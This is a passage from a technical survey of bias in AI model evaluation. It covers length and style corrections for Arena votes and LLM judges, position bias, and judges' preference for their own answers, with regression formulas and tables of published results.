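Longer answers tend to win votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes on the company's own chat platform. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing one won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Many language-model judges also favor longer answers. The longer answer may win because it covers more or only because it looks thorough, and a single vote or verdict doesn't show which.

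The usual remedy is to estimate with a regression how much the evaluator rewards length, then compute the scores as if all answers were equally long. Researchers built this for a language-model judge in early 2024, and Arena applied the same idea to human votes that August. It is the clearest case of a fix transferring from judges to arenas.

### Length control for a judge

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the baseline answers to its 805 instructions and to judge other models' answers against them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer could easily change a model's win rate by prompting it for longer or shorter answers. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary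 information.

They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. To estimate it, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

log-odds(judge prefers m) = (θm − θb) + φm · tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx

The first bracket is the difference in overall strength. In the middle term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φm is the size of the length effect for model m. The tanh function levels off. An answer one standard deviation longer gets 76% of the largest possible effect, and an answer three standard deviations longer gets 99.5%. In the last term, γx is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. This term only makes the other estimates more precise.

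To remove length, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. The middle term vanishes, and the corrected win rate is the average, over all 805 instructions, of

100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) · γx

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% (concise) to 51.6% (detailed).

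A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They then penalized large values of φm so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

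These are some of the models that moved on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

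Proprietary models mostly gained, and the models that lost the most were open models tuned on preference data. Dubois and colleagues note that this pattern would be expected if the developers of those open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. People usually cite this result, but a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so it could be chance. (The 0.92 that Li and colleagues report for AlpacaEval comes from 20 leading models, which are probably harder to rank.) Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. Averaging the win rates on longer and on shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96.

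### Style control for votes

Arena's founders, then working under the name LMSYS, applied the idea to votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = (a − b) + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + γ3·z3 + γ4·z4

Here a and b are the models' scores, as before, and the four z's are differences between the two answers in length, markdown lists, markdown headers and bold text. (Markdown is the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting.) Each difference is relative. For length in tokens, it is

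(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which the analyst then divides by its standard deviation over all battles. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores and the four γ's together, and the leaderboard shows only the scores.

The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation. With a coefficient of 0.25, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.25, or 1.28 to 1, so it wins 56% of the time. On Arena's scale this is worth 0.25 × 173.7, or about 43 points. If the standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented figure), a difference of one standard deviation would correspond to an answer of 650 tokens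 against one of 350. A model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 43 points to the adjustment, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in the November 2026 table.

The adjustment moved small, wordy models down and Anthropic's models up. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On the subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first.

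The separate coefficients are less informative than they seem, because long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Formatting looks negligible next to length in the joint fit, but controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus to 8th, compared with only 14th when controlling for length alone.

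Later in 2024, the Arena team also offered style control for Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge. This version adjusts for style differences between each model's answer and the anchor's. It uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one per model. A shared coefficient is harder for a single developer to manipulate, since that developer's answers are a small part of the data, but it also assumes that length sways the judge equally whichever model wrote the answer.

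When analyzing its own voters' choices, Scale AI also controlled for how long each answer took to load. Slower answers did better, perhaps because people took the wait as a sign of careful thought, though *Worth the Wait?* found no detectable effect of waiting on votes. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. With all the controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat took 1st.

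### Tone and emoji

By 2025, models on Arena had become noticeably more cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds an emoji count and a tone label to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. With this control, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7 rose.

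Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result. These win rates compare answers from different models, so they mix the effect of tone with the strength of the models that use it.

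The tone control also depends on a language model, unlike the earlier controls. A program can count tokens and headers, but Gemini has to judge whether a response is "slightly cheerful", and any systematic error in its labels carries over into the human leaderboard.

#### What Arena applies by default

According to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, so the scores in the top ten above are presumably already adjusted for length, lists, headers and bold text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the Search leaderboard, however, went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores in August 2025 because style had different effects on answers built from web searches. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One accounts for the position of the answers, and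 the other for models from the same company as the chat's earlier replies.

Tone and emoji don't appear to be part of the default. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the changelog lists every change of method since July 2025. As of late October 2026, the changelog had no entry for either.

### Do the fitted numbers carry over?

The procedure works on both votes and verdicts, but that doesn't mean that an operator can apply Arena's 0.249 for length to a judge.

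Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measured the difference between voters and judges directly. They took 5,000 single-turn Arena battles and had six judges, from GPT-4.1 to small open models, decide them again. Their model assumes that people's relative preference for one of two answers, h, and the judge's, j, are linked by

j = β·h + γ·x

where x is a set of measured differences between the answers, such as length. If γ is zero for some feature, the judge treats it exactly as people do. A negative γ means that the judge values the feature less than people do, and a positive one that it values it more.

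Three features stood out, with the same sign for all six judges:

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 | −2.05 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 | −1.27 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.74 |

So the judges cared less than voters about length and more about bold text. An operator who borrowed the voters' coefficients would take too much off for length and too little for bold text. For a judge that ignored length altogether, the borrowed 0.249 would create a new bias, a 43-point penalty for every standard deviation of extra length. (The entries in the table are on each judge's own scale, so they can't be subtracted from Arena's 0.249 to get a coefficient for the judge.)

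DSArena's voters also had a stronger preference than its judges for reports with more pages. But the differences may depend on the subject. On technical prompts alone, Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant gaps, though the smaller sample could easily have missed some.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the rise from 0.94 to 0.98. In early 2024 Arena had not yet adjusted its votes for length. If voters liked length more than the judge did, removing the judge's remaining preference for length should have pushed AlpacaEval further from Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same gap with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They suggest that the conflict arises because they compared individual battles, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole leaderboards. Another possible explanation is that AlpacaEval's leaderboard contained models tuned to score well with that judge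 by giving long answers, so that adjusting for length mostly cancelled the effect of the tuning. The models that fell in the March 2024 table fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

#### From one group of voters to another

The coefficients don't carry over reliably between groups of people either. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people at a conference and online voted on the results. In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's four style terms to 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second:

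| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The 95% intervals for the length coefficients are wide (−0.04 to 0.37 in the first round and 0.24 to 0.56 in the second), so the coefficients could all be equal. But the effect of lists was clearly larger than on Arena in both rounds. The voters, questions and models all differed from Arena's, so it is unclear which of them is responsible.

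A single coefficient can hide differences within one arena, too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, in *What Wins a Vote?*. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds after a longer conversation. Users who keep talking may care less about formatting. Whether or not that explains the difference, an arena with more long conversations would need a smaller correction for bold text.

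### Rewriting an answer and asking the judge again

All the coefficients so far come from answers that happened to differ in length. Such data can't show whether an answer won because it was longer, since no one tested a shorter version of the same answer. With a language-model judge, a researcher can find out by shortening the answer and asking again, much as Arena-Hard swaps the order of the answers.

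Past votes can't isolate the effect of formatting, but an arena could estimate it from future votes by removing the markdown from one of the two answers in a randomly chosen share of battles. No visitor would see both versions of an answer, but the difference in win rates would still estimate the average effect of formatting, because chance alone would decide which answers lost it. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown.

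Formatting is easy to test this way because a program can remove it without changing any words. Length is harder because adding 200 words to an answer adds either information, which makes it better, or padding, which arguably makes it worse. The researcher therefore also has to check how the extra words affected the answer's quality.

#### How large the bias still is

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the best-known warning about judges and style, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. These findings now seem dated, since the best judges in Norman and colleagues' audit nearly always picked the correct answer on JudgeBench, although a judge that recognises correct answers can still favour style.

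Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both, for instance making the better answer shorter and the worse one longer. They kept only the new pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the originally better answer, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

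| Judge | Correct before changes in length | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting | Flipped by emotional tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 32.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were equally accurate on the original pairs, but length misled o4-mini nearly three times as often. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will rank entrants who tailor their answers to it. Auto-J, a model trained specifically as a judge, did worst of the five judges on all three tests.

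Some of the flips are noise. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The filter is also a judge, so the test may have dropped some fair pairs and kept some in which the rewriting changed which answer was better.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs of answers that should tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. In another 50, the content was the same but only one answer used markdown. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

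| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges vary so much that a coefficient fitted to one would be no use for another. Claude Sonnet 4 even preferred the shorter answers. When Soumik instead cut an answer off so that the longer version was more complete, each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

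On 30 of the markdown pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with what Maia Polo and colleagues found for bold text. A judge leaderboard may therefore need a stronger correction for formatting than Arena does, or its operator could strip the formatting before passing the answers to the judge. None of the judges in these two studies is newer than 2025, so current ones may well be better.

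### Is length part of quality?

The main objection to these adjustments is that a longer answer is often longer because it is better. It may include a warning that a shorter one left out, or show the steps of a calculation. LMSYS itself says that showing such steps could raise both length and quality, and that the regression does not include this factor.

Suppose voters want complete answers and don't care about length. Complete answers tend to be longer, so longer answers win more often, and the regression gives length a positive coefficient. If that coefficient is 0.25, a model that always answers completely, and so writes answers one standard deviation longer than its opponents', loses 43 points when scores are adjusted for length, even though no voter is biased toward length.

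The regression partly addresses this problem because it already has a score for each model. If one model is better and wordier than another on every prompt, its score can absorb the advantage, and the length coefficient has to be estimated from differences between battles. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning before they accounted for which model wrote the answer, and 11% after. However, the same model can also write a long, complete answer to one prompt and a short, careless one to the next, and then the length coefficient still partly reflects quality.

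In Compar:IA's votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This hints that users wanted enough detail and then stopped caring about length. A preference for length itself would not level off so soon, although people might also find it hard to see the difference between two long answers.

RSI Arena provides another hint that length is more than a bias. After the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw the votes, the median answer of the model it had trained grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's style-controlled score rose from 207 points below an NVIDIA reference model to 35 points below it. If length were only a bias, and the adjustment had removed all of it, the extra length would not have raised the score. Further training may have improved the model in other ways, but answers with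 a median length of 61 tokens surely left out things that people wanted.

#### Checking the adjusted ranking against something else

If the adjustment removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't involve preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven capability benchmarks. They compared the raw ranking with one adjusted for formatting alone and one adjusted for formatting, length and language, which covers readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. These are the rank correlations for the three benchmarks with the most models in common:

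| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. In RSI Arena, the correlation between the chatbots' benchmark results and their human ratings also fell, from 0.73 without style control to 0.72 with it.

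This counts against reading an adjusted score as a measure of ability with the effects of style removed. It doesn't prove that the adjustment over-corrects, because stronger models may format more for reasons unrelated to their strength, and the raw ranking would then match the benchmarks partly by luck. The benchmarks also cover mostly science, mathematics and code, while Compar:IA's users ask about a wider range of topics. Still, there is no good evidence so far that style control makes a human leaderboard a better measure of ability.

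#### What the adjusted score is for

Defenders can reply that the adjusted score estimates who would win if the answers had the same length and formatting, and was never meant to predict votes. The raw score is better for predicting what users will choose. In the second round of RSI Arena, for example, NVIDIA's model led the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points without style control, which implies that it should win 63% of their battles. With style control it was 7 points behind, so the two were practically level. In 65 extra battles arranged between them, NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18, which is a 66% win rate if the other eight count as half a win each.

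But the adjusted score assumes that a concise model's answers would be just as good if it had to write 300 more words. That situation may never occur, and nobody knows what the model would write if it did.

A better defence of adjusting for length is that developers can change it so easily. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed raised its win rate on AlpacaEval by 14 percentage points, but by only 1.6 points with length control. Even if some of the 14-point gain reflected better answers, a leaderboard that rewards such an instruction gives every developer a reason to add it, and soon all the answers are longer than users need. This argument holds even if length has some value, as long as the raw score rewards length more than it deserves. It applies equally to human voters and model judges, since developers can cater to both.

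Maia Polo and colleagues object to one use of this argument. They argue that an operator who uses a judge to predict human preferences should remove only the difference between the judge's preferences and people's. Completely removing the effect of a feature that both favor could make the judge's predictions worse. An operator who wants to match Arena's raw votes and one who wants to discourage padding should therefore correct the same judge by different amounts.

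#### Style that nobody measured

An adjustment corrects only for the features the analyst chose to measure. Two answers with the same length and formatting can still differ in confidence, warmth or flattery. In Zilinskas and colleagues' fullest regression, the variety of an answer's vocabulary mattered more than bold text or length. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. The four terms in Arena's adjustment don't include vocabulary variety, so developers could still exploit it.

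Adjusting for every such feature is risky, because the longer the list grows, the more of its features are arguably part of quality. Varied vocabulary, for example, may be decoration or may come from a more specific answer. The fullest adjustment moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places and had the lowest correlation with the two broadest comparisons in the table above.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

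## Answer order and a judge's preference for its own answers

Unlike its length, an answer's place on the screen and the identity of its author are not part of the answer, so neither should affect a vote or a verdict. Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. Position bias is much easier to measure because an operator can swap the order of two answers without changing their text, whereas a different author would have written a different answer.

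### Position bias and plain inconsistency

When two answers switch order, a judge may change its verdict because of position bias or random inconsistency. A judge with position bias picks the first answer more or less than half the time, averaged over both orders. Random inconsistency favours neither position, and it also appears when the judge sees the same answers twice in the same order.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a slot by comparing its verdicts on the same pair in both orders. Each verdict gets a score from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for one model's answer and b is its preference for the first slot, the verdict is q + b when that answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore b, and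 half their difference is q. Guessing adds noise to both estimates, so it takes many pairs to establish a bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that if a judge has no position bias and picks the answer it prefers with probability p, swapping the answers changes its winner on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than half. In their experiment with four families of open-weight judges, Gemma 2 changed its winner on 78.8% of pairs. Random choice alone can't explain that rate, but picking the first answer about 88% of the time regardless of content would. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) changed their winners on fewer than half of pairs, so either randomness or position bias could explain their reversals.

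*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. The position score is the share of verdicts for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second.

| Judge | Position score | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Same verdict after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
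| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini are about equally consistent, but only GPT-4o-mini leans clearly towards one slot. Qwen3-32B mostly wavers between a win and a tie. (The reverse also happens: a judge can be fairly consistent and still biased on the pairs where it does waver.)

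#### The direction depends on the prompt

GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, in 273 of the 329 comparisons that the study counted as affected by order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of its 908, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no position bias.

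The layout of the prompt affects which position a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, all cut to about the same relative length. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the second slot 3.6 times as often as the first. When the article came first, it stuck to the first slot 52 times as often as the second. An operator who edits the judge's prompt therefore has to measure the bias again.

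Position bias probably affects close contests most. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't detect a difference. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion first cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. Some of that reduction doesn't require better judgment, because a judge that answers "equal" both times counts as consistent, even though one that always did so couldn't rank anything.

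### What each remedy removes

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two models, A and B, are equally good. If A's answer always comes first, A wins 60% of battles and appears to lead by 70 points on Arena's scale.

Randomizing the order removes this false lead. A wins 60% of the battles in which it comes first and 40% of the others, so it wins half overall. In a small sample, A may come first more often by chance, but the usual confidence interval allows for that.

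Judging every pair in both orders balances the order exactly but takes twice as many judgments. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks A both times on 24% of pairs and B both times on another 24%. On the remaining 52% its verdicts conflict, and the operator records a tie. A fair coin would produce conflicts on 50% of pairs, so the reversal rate alone is not enough to detect this judge's bias toward the first answer. The bias shows in how the conflicts divide, since the judge picks the first answer twice on 36% of all pairs and the second twice on only 16%.

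An order term puts the bias into the ranking model:

log-odds(first answer wins) = (a − b) + β

Here a and b are the scores of the models shown first and second, and β is the bias, in this case ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The regression needs battles in both orders, because if A always came first, it could not separate A's lead from the advantage of being shown first.

The remedies differ when the models are unequal. Suppose A is 100 points better, so an unbiased judge would pick it 64.0% of the time. The biased judge picks it 72.7% of the time when it comes first and 54.2% when it comes second. The average is 63.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 96 points.

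| Procedure | Equal models | A truly 100 points better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A always first | A leads by 70 | A leads by 170 |
| Random order | level | A leads by 96 |
| Both orders, averaged | level | A leads by 96 |
| Random order with an order term | level | A leads by 100 |

A 4-point loss is minor, but the loss grows quickly with the bias. If the judge picks the first answer 90% of the time between equal models, averaging over both orders shrinks the 100-point lead to 37. An order term restores the lead but not the lost information, because most of this judge's verdicts depend on which answer comes first. The judge would need to give about 2.8 times as many verdicts as an unbiased judge to measure the lead equally precisely.

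#### Position bias in human voters

Randomizing the order of answers and including a term for order in the statistical model work for human votes as well as for a language-model judge's verdicts, but only the language-model judge can compare the same pair in both orders.

Little is known about how strongly position affects human voters. Annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' study preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on four of five criteria. That is about the size of the bias in the example, but it would also arise without position bias if the better models supplied answer A more often. Arena's position term covers only battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. An arena that places answers at random could measure the bias by counting how often the left answer wins. With 100,000 untied votes, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points.

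Order bias doesn't cancel out if placement isn't random. For example, a site that put whichever answer finished first on the left would give fast models a lasting advantage. Voters may also differ in their bias. If half of them strongly favor the left answer and half the right, the average bias is zero and a single order term won't detect the problem, yet the leads between models still shrink as they do with the 90% judge. A judge leaderboard can estimate a separate order term for each judge, but an arena usually can't do this for its voters because most cast too few votes.

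### OSCAR and the sensitivity of judges

This shrinkage can make a judge look worse than it is. Some ranking methods estimate each judge's sensitivity, or how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality, and researchers use it to decide which judges to trust. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring position multiplies a judge's estimated sensitivity by about 1 − D² when answers are close in quality. D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. The 60% judge has a D of 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.96, and the 90% judge has a D of 0.8, which gives a factor of 0.36. Balancing or averaging the two orders doesn't prevent this shrinkage.

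OSCAR estimates everything together. For judge k,

log-odds(first answer wins) = γk·(a − b) + βk + λk·L + φk·F

where γk is the judge's sensitivity and βk its position bias. L is the difference in the (log) length of the answers. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 65,208 existing verdicts in four datasets. On one dataset, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once they corrected for its strong preference for the second answer. The loss of sensitivity across 15 judges closely followed the predicted factor. The correction did not help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons and had a corrected sensitivity of zero.

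Adding the position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. Much of that reduction may come from predicting which slot the judge will pick, which doesn't help compare the models. The effect on rankings was smaller. On MT-Bench, the judge's ranking of six models had differed from the human-vote ranking only in placing claude-v1 first, ahead of GPT-4, and the position term swapped the two. With position included, the length and family terms clearly improved prediction on only one of the four datasets.

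### Whether more comparisons help

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that leaderboard operators respond to unreliable judges by running ever more comparisons, which can't remove a systematic bias. They are right about any bias that the design doesn't balance. Suppose a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time compares two equal models, and model A appears first in 70% of battles. A wins 54% of them and appears to lead by 28 rating points. After 100 battles the margin of error is about 68 points, so the lead could easily be chance. After 100,000 it is about 2 points, and the false lead looks certain. In the MT-Bench data they used, claude-v1 did appear second far more often than first.

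When two models are equally good, randomizing the order of their answers eliminates position bias in expectation, whichever slot the judge prefers. It doesn't reduce length bias or self-preference, because those don't depend on where an answer appears. The claim that random order can't eliminate such biases in expectation is therefore too broad.

Their own remedy is a statistical model with terms for answer order, length and self-preference. It combines pairwise verdicts with marks out of ten and adds a term for how harshly a judge marks. That term matters only for marks, since in a pairwise comparison the harshness applies to both answers and cancels. In simulations with 30 models, this method usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averages did.

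The results on real data are weaker than Katoch and colleagues suggest. They report a preference for the second position of 0.165 in log-odds, but the 95% interval runs from 0.253 in favour of the second position to 0.076 in favour of the first. The length effect of 0.163 is clearer (0.058 to 0.268). They give no interval for their largest estimate, a preference of 0.411 for models from the judge's own company.

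### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A judge that is also the best model in a contest should prefer its own answers most of the time, because they are usually better. How often a judge picks its own answers is therefore weak evidence of bias unless answer quality is also measured in some other way.

When questions have known answers, a researcher can count only the cases where the judge prefers its own wrong answer to the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this count can mislead, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer and might pick any wrong answer over it. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6%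 of the apparent self-preference. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Gemma 2 9B on open-ended prompts, 22.9 of the original 43.5 points of apparent self-preference remained.

#### Pairs of equal quality

Open-ended prompts usually have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline,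 the rate at which the same judge chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

| Judge | Chose itself both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

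Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers, so self-preference is not universal. Making the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria and taking the majority result reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the strongly biased judges.

These figures depend on whether the pairs really were equal. The two markers differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the permitted gap. If the markers undervalued LongCat's answers, LongCat may have been right to prefer its own.

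The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. It counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so whatever the judge's taste, it always equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after their order is swapped. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers will still appear to favour itself.

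#### Recent judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is how much higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured themselves. (The ranks here follow from the published win rates and differences.)

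| Model | Own rank for its answers | Other judges' rank | Difference | Share of rivals it ranked below itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

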